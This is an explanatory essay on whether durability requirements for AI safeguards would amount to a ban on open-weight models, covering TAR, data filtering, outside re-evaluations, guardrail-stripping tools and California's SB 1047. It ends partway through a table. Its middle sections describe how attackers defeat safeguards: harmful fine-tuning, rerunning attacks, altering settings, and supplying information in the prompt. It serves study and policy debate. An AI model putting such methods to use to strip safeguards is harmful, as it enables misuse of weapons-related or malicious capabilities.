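# Would requiring tamper-resistant safeguards amount to banning open-weight AI models?

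## The argument that an unmeetable condition is a ban

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that the model uses to turn an input into an output. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models. OpenAI's GPT-5 is closed, which means customers send it requests while OpenAI keeps the weights. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers publish the weights without the training code or data, and some, including Meta, attach restrictive licences.

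Developers usually train these models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. Some proposals include a durability requirement, under which a developer could publish the weights of a very capable model only after showing that such safeguards withstand a stated amount of effort to remove them. Many advocates of open models reply that nobody can meet this requirement, so it is in effect a ban on open release above some level of capability. Supporters of strict conditions answer that a release is permanent, and that anyone who wants to release a model should have to show that doing so is safe.

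### How safeguards come off, and why a release is final

A company that runs a model on its own computers can put filters around it, watch for misuse and close accounts. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters, and the company cannot see how they use it. The remaining protection is in the weights themselves, mostly from the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests.

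Fine-tuning can undo that training by the same means that produced it. Fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model on new data, which changes its weights. A clinic might fine-tune a model on medical notes to draft better ones. Someone else might fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with helpful answers until it stops refusing, or on technical material that gives it an ability it lacked. Harmful fine-tuning is one kind of tampering, which means any change to a model's weights or internal workings that aims to remove safeguards or draw out harmful abilities. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model, so a practical defence can at best make removing them onerous. On this view, tamper resistance, or durability, is the amount of effort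 a safeguard withstands before it fails.

People have already deliberately removed the guardrails from many released models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions of advanced models.

This matters more because a developer cannot take back an open-weight model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, which by Casper and colleagues' figure was drawing more than three million downloads a month. A hosting site can delete its copy, which according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI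 Safety Report*, puts a real barrier in front of many casual users. But a motivated person can find a copy that someone else stored or reposted. The developer can also publish a repaired version, but nobody has to install it. An error of judgement about an open model therefore lasts as long as the copies do, even after the developer notices it, and this creates pressure to settle the question of safety before release.

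### What openness is worth

The first argument against strict conditions is that they would take away the benefits of open weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let people without that money build on the result. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of adapting a model to a minority language or to legal drafting. Users can also run the model on their own machines and keep sensitive data there, and more researchers can test it and find its flaws.

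Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) also argue, in the Stanford University policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, that closed models concentrate power. The developer of a closed model decides for everyone which uses are acceptable, and many products may come to depend on that one model. With open weights, the people who adapt and use the model make more of those decisions themselves. They also point out that some research, including work on how models function internally, needs access to the weights.

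Much of this is common ground. Anthropic, which develops closed models and wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, wrote in July 2026 that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". The disagreement is about the most capable models. Here Bengio and colleagues note, without taking a side, that it is an open question whether some open-weight models should face special requirements, such as more rigorous testing before release, or receive special exemptions, for instance from reporting duties. They also estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models led the best open ones by less than a year. If that lag holds, open developers will soon reach abilities that only closed models have today, and a rule about those abilities will soon affect real open models.

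### The argument in premises

A de facto ban is a rule that prohibits nothing in its text but sets conditions nobody can meet. The charge that a rule amounts to such a ban predates the current proposals about tamper resistance. In December 2023 AI Snake Oil's *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* warned about rules requiring developers to make their models' output traceable and rules holding them liable for harm that others do with their models. Imposing these on open developers, it argued, "would lead to a de facto ban". According to the Stanford brief that the article summarised, developers make text traceable by watermarking it, but existing watermarks for language models do not persist once somebody fine-tunes the model. A traceability requirement that applied to all developers might therefore be one that only closed developers could meet.

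Applied to tamper resistance, the argument runs as follows.

1. A developer may publish the weights of a model above the capability threshold only if the model's safeguards withstand a determined attacker.
2. No safeguard withstands a determined attacker.
3. So no developer may publish the weights of any model above the threshold.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Whether it deserves the name of a ban on open-weight models depends on how one reads them.

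The second premise is an empirical claim about current techniques, and as of 2026 it has good support. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write that no known method definitively prevents further training of open weights, and they prove a limit on what one broad class of defences can achieve against a knowledgeable attacker. Developers have generally not tried very hard either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists Llama 4 Maverick, among other open releases, with the remark "No tamper-resistant safeguards". Still, if the rule is a ban only because no adequate technique exists, it would stop being one once such a technique was developed. An opponent of the rule can fairly reply that this does not help anyone who wants to publish a model this year.

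The argument works only if "determined attacker" means the same thing in both premises. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, a formal framework from 2024, separates two standards that the phrase conflates. A model has strong resistance if no amount of harmful training pushes it past a set level of harmfulness. It has weak resistance if getting past that level takes at least a set number of training steps, enough to make the attack too expensive. Evidence that every safeguard eventually fails refutes strong resistance, but it does not show that a rule requiring weak resistance is impossible to meet, because a safeguard may last the required number of steps before it fails.

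The conclusion is also narrower than the slogan suggests, because it covers only models above a threshold. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but also asks for a ban on dangerous models that fail their safety assessments. These positions are consistent, though for a developer whose model fails, the narrower ban would have much the same effect as a general one.

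### Three rules in one notation

A little notation helps to keep apart rules that the debate tends to blur. Let c be the attacker's budget: the computing power, data, skill and time that go into tampering. Let K(c) be the greatest dangerous ability an attacker can get out of the released model with a budget of c or less. K never falls as c grows, since a richer attacker can always do what a poorer one does. Let S be the level at which the safeguards hold the model when nobody tampers with it, T the capability threshold, and K0 the dangerous ability that people can already get elsewhere. Finally, C is the particular budget that a rule tells developers to plan for. Three rules can then be written down:

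- Durability requirement: for a model whose ability without safeguards is T or more, K(c) = S for every c up to C.
- Capability ceiling: K(C) < T.
- Marginal-risk test: K(C) − K0 < m, where m is the tolerance, the extra risk that the rule accepts.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines tamper resistance using a hitting time, which is the number of training steps a given attack needs to bring the model's error on a harmful task down to a set threshold. A guarantee of tamper resistance is a lower bound on that number for the fastest attack in a named family. A claim that safeguards are durable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the threshold and the family of attacks. If the claim is about the attacker's total effort, it also needs a figure for any preparation done before training begins.

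An invented example shows how the three rules relate. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures dangerous ability, T is 60, an ability of 55 is already available elsewhere, and the tolerance is 10. Four developers want to publish models. Each model's safeguards keep its ability at 20 when nobody tampers with them, but an attacker with budget C can remove them all.

| Model (invented) | K(C) | Durability requirement | Capability ceiling | Marginal-risk test |
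|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 40 | free (below T) | free | free |
| Birch | 58 | free (below T) | free | free |
| Cedar | 63 | blocked | blocked | free (adds 8) |
| Damson | 85 | blocked | blocked | blocked (adds 30) |

As long as budget C defeats every safeguard, the durability requirement and the capability ceiling allow and block the same models. No model that the durability requirement covers can pass it, and the models it does not cover are exactly those with K(C) below T. The advocates are therefore right that an unmeetable durability requirement is a capability ceiling, but Alder and Birch can still be released without any evidence that their safeguards are durable.

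The two rules give different results once safeguards start to work. Suppose a new method holds Damson to 45 against an attacker with budget C. Damson still fails a strict durability requirement, because 45 is well above 20, but it now passes both the ceiling and the marginal-risk test. A legislator who cares about what attackers end up with, rather than about safeguards for their own sake, has reason to write the rule in terms of K(C).

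The marginal-risk test is the most permissive of the three in the table, and its weakness is that K0 rises with each release. Publishing a model at 64 raises K0 to 64, which allows one at 73 and then one at 82, since each adds 9. After those three releases, Damson, at 85, adds only 3 and passes too. Bengio and colleagues warn that releases which each look acceptable can compound into a substantial rise in total risk. The starting value of K0 is also open to dispute. Bommasani and colleagues would compare an open model with closed models or with older technology such as search engines, and these two baselines can differ widely.

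### Four settings behind the word "ban"

Anyone who calls a durability requirement a ban, or denies it, is assuming values for four things that a rule has to fix.

The number of models the invented rule blocks depends on the capability threshold, T. The rule blocks none of the four models when T is 90 and all of them when T is 30. At 30, the rule can fairly be called "a ban on open-weight models" for this group.

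Whether any model can pass depends on the attacker budget, C. If C is zero, a model only has to behave well as released, and if C is unlimited, no model can pass. Between these extremes, a single figure for computing power is not enough, because a realistic attacker also controls the fine-tuning settings and will not keep to the ones the defender tested, as *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) stresses. There is a sensible upper limit on C. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* excludes attackers who can afford to train a large model from scratch and leaves them to be dealt with by controls on computing power. These attackers hardly need the published weights, so a rule that sets C that high blocks releases without denying them much.

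A rule must also specify what has to survive: the model's tendency to refuse, its lack of knowledge about some dangerous subject, or simply a low K(C). The 2024 framework adds two conditions. A defence should generalise to harmful examples the developer has never seen, because the developer will not have the attacker's data. The model should also remain trainable for harmless purposes, though the framework treats this condition as optional because a model that nobody can fine-tune for anything is still protected. But a developer who met a durability requirement that way would publish weights that nobody could adapt to a minority language or a clinic's notes, which would remove much of the reason for publishing them.

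The remaining issue is the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The evidence will often be inconclusive because researchers still find it hard to evaluate how robust a safeguard is. Suppose tests put Cedar's K(C) between 52 and 68, and T is 60. If the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold, Cedar stays unpublished, but if a regulator has to show that it is above, the weights are released and can't be recalled.

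## Whether any current safeguard survives: two lines of experiment

Since 2024, several groups have tested whether safeguards withstand a determined attacker. In most of their experiments, they fine-tune a protected model on dangerous material and measure how much dangerous ability comes back. They usually count the attacker's effort in training steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly.

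A handful of fine-tuning steps undoes ordinary refusal training. Two newer defences have lasted much longer, at least in their developers' own tests. One trains the model against simulated attacks, and the other keeps dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it.

### Training a model to outlast an attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, aimed to show that progress on durable safeguards was possible. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates the attack before the developer releases the weights. They applied it in five stages to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters.

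1. The developer adds an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this was extra training that scrambles the model's internal processing of text on dangerous subjects. This safeguard does not have to resist tampering.
2. The program picks an attack from a prepared set and runs it on the model for 64 steps, keeping the original weights to one side.
3. It measures how well the attacked version handles dangerous text.
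4. It adjusts the original weights slightly, in the direction that would have left the attacked version less capable. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of every weight through all 64 steps, so the method uses an approximation that treats the attacker's changes as fixed.
5. In the same adjustment, it pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour on harmless text, to limit the loss of ordinary ability.

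For dangerous knowledge, the program goes through stages 2 to 5 a total of 750 times. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

a · E[D(attack(θ))] + b · R(θ)

Here D is low when a model is useless on dangerous subjects, E is the average over the simulated attacks, and R is low when the model still behaves normally on harmless text. The numbers a and b, which were 4 and 1 for biology, set the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

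The choice of D mattered a great deal. The researchers got better results from rewarding uncertainty, meaning that the attacked model spreads its guesses over many possible next words, than from making the attacker's training error as large as possible. When they maximized the error, it rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell again, so the attacker was set back very little. With uncertainty as the goal, by the end of training the simulated attacker made no progress at any point in its 64 steps.

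To test the result, they assumed an attacker with full access to the weights but only enough computing power for about 500 steps. They ran 26 attacks on the model protected against biological misuse and 24 on each of the chemistry and cybersecurity versions. They scored the models on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge closely related to dangerous facts without asking for those facts directly. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The table shows the results from the final version of the paper.

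| Subject | WMDP score with no safeguard | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, average after attacks | Best earlier method, average after attacks | General knowledge without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

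The attacks restored most of the lost knowledge in every model with an earlier defence, but very little of it in the TAR models. TAR also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge exam by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It did much less to protect refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get a harmful answer succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training.

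These figures are also a flawed measure of durability because they are averages over attacks, while K(C) is the greatest ability that any attack within the budget can recover. An attacker with several options will use the one that works, and Tamirisa and colleagues themselves reported that TAR's resistance varied across some kinds of attack.

### Other people's tests of TAR

In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues from Princeton University and Google re-evaluated two defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They attacked the protected models that TAR's developers had released, and did the same with RepNoise, a defence that pushes the model's internal processing of harmful requests towards random noise. They used only the kinds of attack that each defence was supposed to withstand.

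Qi and colleagues' simplest test was to repeat the attacks. The original RepNoise test presented the attacker's examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the settings they tried, the most successful run left the protected model about as harmful as one with no defence. They then repeated three attacks on TAR. Its developers had reported two of these as complete failures and the third as a partial success that brought the score to about 45%. Over five runs, each of the three attacks brought the score above 60% at least once, close to that of the unprotected model. The developers' figures all fell within the range of the new runs, so they were accurate but gave little idea of how widely the results varied.

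That variation matters because attackers can try again. If an attack works in one run out of three, someone who runs it five times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (2/3)⁵). A defence that defeats most single attempts may therefore only multiply the attacker's costs by five, and Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may cost only tens of dollars.

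The attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues used different training software, and again when they slightly altered the settings. In one case they did not need an attack. The first public version of the TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions, roughly what guessing would give. When they put the same questions in the chat format the model normally uses and read its full answers, it scored more than 45%. The original test had missed much of the knowledge that remained in the model.

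Meanwhile, TAR's developers had found that the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained a lot of biology, so the training had been protecting some of what it was supposed to remove. They released a corrected model, and the change of format no longer raised its score. But the corrected model often produced nonsense when asked harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on a test of arithmetic word problems, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama model. On another test, it complied with 18.8% of harmful requests outside biology, up from 4.3%.

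Qi and colleagues also looked at why TAR stopped some attacks. They found a sharp disturbance in the first few steps of the attacker's training, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. An attack that got past those steps succeeded. TAR's developers thought they had solved a similar problem by changing D.

The paper's claims became more modest over the same period. The first version, from August 2024, claimed resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, and Qi and colleagues give the figure as 5,000. The version that Tamirisa and colleagues posted in February 2025 claims resistance to hundreds. It cites the re-evaluation and thanks Qi and four of his co-authors for discussions. Judging by the timing and the acknowledgement, the criticism probably prompted the change. Anyone who cites TAR as proof that safeguards can last for thousands of steps is relying on a claim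 that Tamirisa and colleagues have dropped.

Other defences have the same problem as TAR. Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack them, the best defences last for several hundred steps. Regulators therefore have good reason to require outside durability tests in addition to the developer's own.

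TAR still makes some attacks harder, and Qi and colleagues accept that later versions may do better. They suggest that developers make narrower, more specific claims, as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A durability requirement with a stated attacker budget would work in the same way, but someone would first have to build a safeguard that could earn a useful rating.

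### Keeping the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach. The researchers, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, suspected that defences kept failing because developers added them after the model had learned the dangerous material. So they removed that material from the training data and trained new models from scratch.

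Training data for a language model contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many to check each one slowly. The researchers used two filters in sequence. The first searched for a list of terms common in research on dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. The rest went to a small language model that the researchers had trained to distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second filter and removed every document the first had flagged, between 8% and 10% of the total.

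Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model could score 46% on the original WMDP biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. To make sure they were measuring knowledge, the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also built a harder version of the test, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and on tests of other subjects they did as well as the unfiltered model.

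For the attack, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 24,453 documents about biology closely related to the dangerous kind. Two passes through the documents came to about 300 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end, which the researchers put at more than ten times what the best defences added after training could achieve.

O'Brien and colleagues mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own internal processing of harmful material. Before any tampering, the two approaches performed about equally well, but they differed under fine-tuning, even when it was not hostile. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models still lacked the harmful knowledge. This matters to honest users too, since a clinic that adapts a model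 to its own notes should not remove the safeguards by accident. The comparison left out TAR because it was expensive and delicate to run, so the tenfold advantage is over other methods.

The main qualification is that the people who built the defence also designed the attacks. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks would probably recover more, and TAR's history is a reason to take that seriously. Even if a safeguard withstands every attack tested, another attack within the same budget could still break it.

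### Why ignorance lasts longer than concealment

A model that has learned to refuse still contains the knowledge it refuses to share. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier account in which fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" and leaves the abilities underneath unchanged. The same seems to be true of many methods meant to make a model forget. An attacker can therefore use a few examples to bring back what the weights already hold, and those examples need not contain much of the dangerous information.

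A filtered model doesn't have the information to recover, so an attacker has to supply it. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not a lot in absolute terms, and that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand. They think good data may be the real obstacle. Producing the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and those are fairly harmless stand-ins for data on real weapons, which would be harder to put together. If they are right, their experiment understates the protection, because the simulated attacker was given a ready-made collection of documents. But they also say that nobody yet understands how the effort of collecting such data relates to how well the attack works.

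An attacker can also supply the information more easily by putting it in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer. The filtered models did well, about as well as the unfiltered one, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstract, so the two defences complement each other, and a model with both was harder to attack in several other ways. However, no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

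How much this matters depends on what the attacker needs from the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage can also read it, in which case the model adds little. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and a model that knows the field may likewise search better than one that doesn't. They know of no direct test of this in large models. If a model that knows the field does search much better, filtering would protect against more than the open-book test suggests.

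Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It works when the danger depends on precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents, as in the biology experiments. It does not reliably stop a model from producing abuse or trying to comply with harmful requests, because neither requires special knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has worked for whole scientific fields but not for narrower topics. They leave open whether it can work where dangerous and useful skills overlap, as in hacking, where attack and defence draw on much of the same knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* could therefore support a rule about biological weapons, but there is very little evidence to support one about cyberattacks.

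### From seven billion parameters to the frontier

The experiments described so far used models of about seven or eight billion parameters, while the largest frontier models have trillions. The most important unanswered question about filtering is probably whether it would still work at that size.

The attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. An essay on biological risk, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at roughly $200. The filtered models were still resistant at that point, so this figure is a lower bound on the cost of breaking them, and it excludes the cost of data. It is still very little compared with what a serious attacker could spend.

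The essay then estimates how much removing a useful safeguard would have to cost. If the aim is to keep that cost above $10,000 for three years, to give other defences time to catch up, it has to start higher because computing gets cheaper. If only hardware improves, by a factor of 1.4 a year, removal would have to cost about $27,000 today (10,000 × 1.4³), more than 100 times the $200 figure. If training methods also keep improving at their recent estimated rate, the combined factor is 4.2 a year and removal would have to cost roughly $700,000 today, more than 3,000 times the $200 figure.

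Larger models might close some of this gap by themselves. The essay supposes that the cost of removal grows with the number of parameters N according to

cost = $200 × (N / 7 billion)ᵏ

If k is 1, a model 100 times larger costs 100 times as much to attack. This is roughly what to expect if the number of steps stays the same, since each step costs more on a larger model. For a model of 700 billion parameters to reach the three-year target, k would have to be about 1.1 on the first assumption and about 1.8 on the second, so the number of steps would also have to rise with size. There are reasons to expect it to fall instead. Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, and they may be better at working out the missing facts from related material that the filter left in. The essay's author knew of no published measurements of k for any safeguard, so no known data rule out either an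 optimistic or a pessimistic view.

The one indication from a much larger model is discouraging. Casper and colleagues mention that filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss, which they take to mean that the details of the filtering matter a good deal. Other developers have mentioned filtering their training data, but when O'Brien and colleagues wrote in August 2025, none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

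Nobody would spend more to remove a safeguard than it would cost to train a similar model from scratch, and that training cost also falls every year. The essay's example is Evo 2, a model that learned from DNA sequences instead of text and cost an estimated $10 million to train. At the faster rate of decline, training an equivalent model would cost less than $100,000 within about four years. Even a perfect safeguard on an open-weight model would therefore work for only a limited time, and a durability requirement would have to specify how long the protection should last.

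### Released models in 2026

The models that people download are far behind these laboratory results. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), republished from the Financial Times, describes a May 2026 test by the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, of how easily the guardrails could be removed. The journalists stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using free software and no specialist hardware. Between them, the altered models they tested answered questions about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The software's developer said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads in total, and that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

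Google told the newspaper that this was a known problem for all open models and that it tests its own rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses what a model can do before publishing it, and withholds any version it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Because that policy is based on capabilities, it does not depend on refusals surviving. It is close to a capability ceiling that Meta applies to itself.

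The test shows that an attacker with ten minutes and a normal computer can defeat the safeguards on some of the most widely used open models. Those safeguards were the ordinary kind, not designed to resist tampering. The altered models would answer, but the test doesn't show whether their answers were correct or told anyone more than they could find elsewhere. K(C) and the marginal-risk test both depend on that.

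Models with purpose-built defences have also done badly this year. *TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) was designed to address the problem that each research group had been using its own attacks and scoring. It tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and tampering, it searches through many attack settings, which addresses the weakness that Qi and colleagues had found in earlier tests. Defences added after the main training largely failed. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports a similar result for recent defences against fine-tuning.

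Few developers publish tests of this kind on their own models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that the leading open-weight developers thoroughly examine what their models can do without safeguards. Casper and colleagues found no tampering tests in the technical reports of most leading open models. The only exception they knew of was gpt-oss, which OpenAI tested before release by fine-tuning it for harmful abilities. Together with the missing safeguards in Llama 4 Maverick, this suggests that one reason no released model has passed a demanding durability test is that so few developers have tried.

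### Which version of the premise holds

The statement that no safeguard withstands a determined attacker covers several claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The table sorts the evidence by safeguard. The step counts are only roughly comparable, because a step in one experiment can cover several times as much text as a step in another.

| Safeguard | Models tested | Longest resistance reported | What defeated it |
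|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | Many released models, including Llama 3.3 | A handful of steps | Free software, in under ten minutes |
| Defences added after training, including TAR | Mostly around 7 to 8 billion parameters | Thousands of steps by developers' early claims, several hundred in outside tests | Repeated runs and small changes to the attack |
| Filtered training data | 6.9 billion parameters, biology only | Up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | Relevant information in the prompt |

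The premise is true for refusal training at any budget a law would plausibly specify. It is also true for defences added after training if the attacker can run several hundred steps and make a few repeat attempts. The defended models in these tests were mostly small, but nothing in the results suggests that larger ones would do better.

The premise that no current safeguard survives is false in one narrow case. Filtering the training data kept specialised biological knowledge out of a small model through about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, in tests run by the safeguard's own builders. The filter fails if the attacker can also give the model documents to read. Real attackers can do that, so a rule that ignored it would test developers against an unrealistically weak opponent. There is no good evidence either way for frontier models.

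Nobody has shown the stronger claim, that durable safeguards are impossible. Leaving aside attackers who can afford to train their own model, this would mean that an attacker can always restore a dangerous ability for far less than that training would cost. The proof by Rosati and colleagues covers one broad class of defences, and the experiments cover particular methods at particular sizes. *Deep Ignorance* is a reason for some caution about pessimistic forecasts, because the several years of failures before it could have suggested that a few hundred steps was about the limit.

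A durability requirement that a developer could meet today would have to be very narrow. It would cover only biological knowledge, and only fine-tuning attacks of up to around 10,000 steps, or about $200 of computing. The only way a developer might comply is by filtering the data before training, so existing models could not be made to comply. The rule would not address hacking, or attackers who can get the biological knowledge from a good textbook.

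## California's SB 1047: the bill accused of banning open weights

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the first large test of the claim that requiring tamper-resistant safeguards would ban open-weight models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September after several rounds of amendments. The bill called for the developer of a very large model to guard against harm from modified copies as well as from the original, though it never explicitly required safeguards to be durable. Critics argued that nobody who publishes a model's weights can guard against harm from modified copies.

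### What the bill required

The bill would have applied to very few models. Its final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing. The journalist Timothy B. Lee examined what that meant for open models in *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* (Understanding AI, July 2024). Meta had just released Llama 3.1, by far the most powerful open-weight model up to then. Training it had taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold, but Lee thought Meta's next generation could easily exceed it.

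The harms were also very large. A "critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition included other harms of similar gravity.

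Early versions of the bill demanded the most of developers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March text, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability. A hazardous capability was an ability to help cause one of the listed harms in a way that would be much harder without such a model. The ability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model.

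That rule made sense, because a developer that tests only the finished model with its safeguards on measures S and not K(C).

A developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability could still train the model, and could release it with reasonable safeguards unless an unreasonable risk remained. But the developer also needed what the committee called a "kill switch", which could stop every copy of the model and its derivatives on any computer. Developers can't stop copies on other people's machines, so this provision, taken at face value, would have ruled out open release for any covered model that might be dangerous.

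By the end of August 2024 the bill looked quite different. Four duties in the final text concerned modified models:

- Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, misuse and "unsafe post-training modifications". The bill's definition of a modification included removing safeguards.
- The developer's written safety plan had to explain how its tests assessed the risks from such modifications.
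- Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care to put in place safeguards that would prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm.
- The developer could not release the model at all if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm.

The duty to protect against unsafe modifications was mainly about computer security, though it is the duty that sounds most like a durability requirement. It covered the model and the derivatives "controlled by the developer", and a developer does not control a downloaded copy. An open-weight developer could have complied by guarding the weights until release. The developer could also have tested a copy with the refusals removed, as the safety plan required.

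Most of the dispute was about the duties on safeguards and release, which had no such limit. Some news coverage missed this. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described liability for harm from models that developers "directly control", which fits the shutdown provision but not the ban on risky releases.

### Why critics called it a ban

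Lee set out the objection while the bill still asked for "reasonable assurance" of safety. He argued that a developer had to give that assurance for derivatives as well as for its own model, but probably couldn't stop other people from fine-tuning a published model until it no longer refused anything. The developer therefore couldn't honestly give the assurance, and the only way to comply might be to keep the weights private.

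He compared this to requiring a truck maker to certify that nobody would use its trucks for a critical harm. Someone can turn a truck into a bomb, so no manufacturer could certify this, and the rule would in effect ban trucks. Lee also doubted that a developer could defend itself by pointing to a model's benefits, such as finding security flaws before attackers do. A company's lawyers would advise against release because the law was unclear and millions of dollars were at stake. He predicted a market with strong closed models and much weaker open ones.

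The legislature's staff had noticed the same problem. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), supported the bill and called its requirements "not onerous", but it also examined the rule on fine-tuning. Under that rule, the original developer remained responsible for a modified model until someone had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing that defined a covered model. For comparison, the committee cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. By OpenAI's account, fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of GPT-4's reported training data. The committee considered whether a developer could guarantee safety all the way up to the threshold and wrote that it was "not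 clear that this is possible".

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher, complained at an event in San Francisco that July that he would have a hard time knowing how to comply with the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should fall on the user who intended the harm, since a developer cannot foresee or block every use.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that if the original developer was liable for other people's misuse, the "natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models." She argued that small companies would suffer most because they rely on advanced models released by larger companies. She also objected that nobody would build a product on a model its developer could switch off, although by then the shutdown provision covered only copies the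 developer controlled.

Lofgren relied on *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency. The report advised the government not to restrict such models for the time being and to watch for new risks. This was a reasonable argument against restricting the open models of 2024, but a weaker one against SB 1047, which would have applied only to models larger than any open-weight model then available. Lofgren allowed that dangerous enough capabilities might justify the bill's precautions, but she thought the evidence suggested otherwise.

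### What the amendments changed

Wiener amended the bill repeatedly, and several of the changes were meant to reassure open-model developers. The table gives the main ones.

| Change | What it answered | What it left |
|---|---|---|
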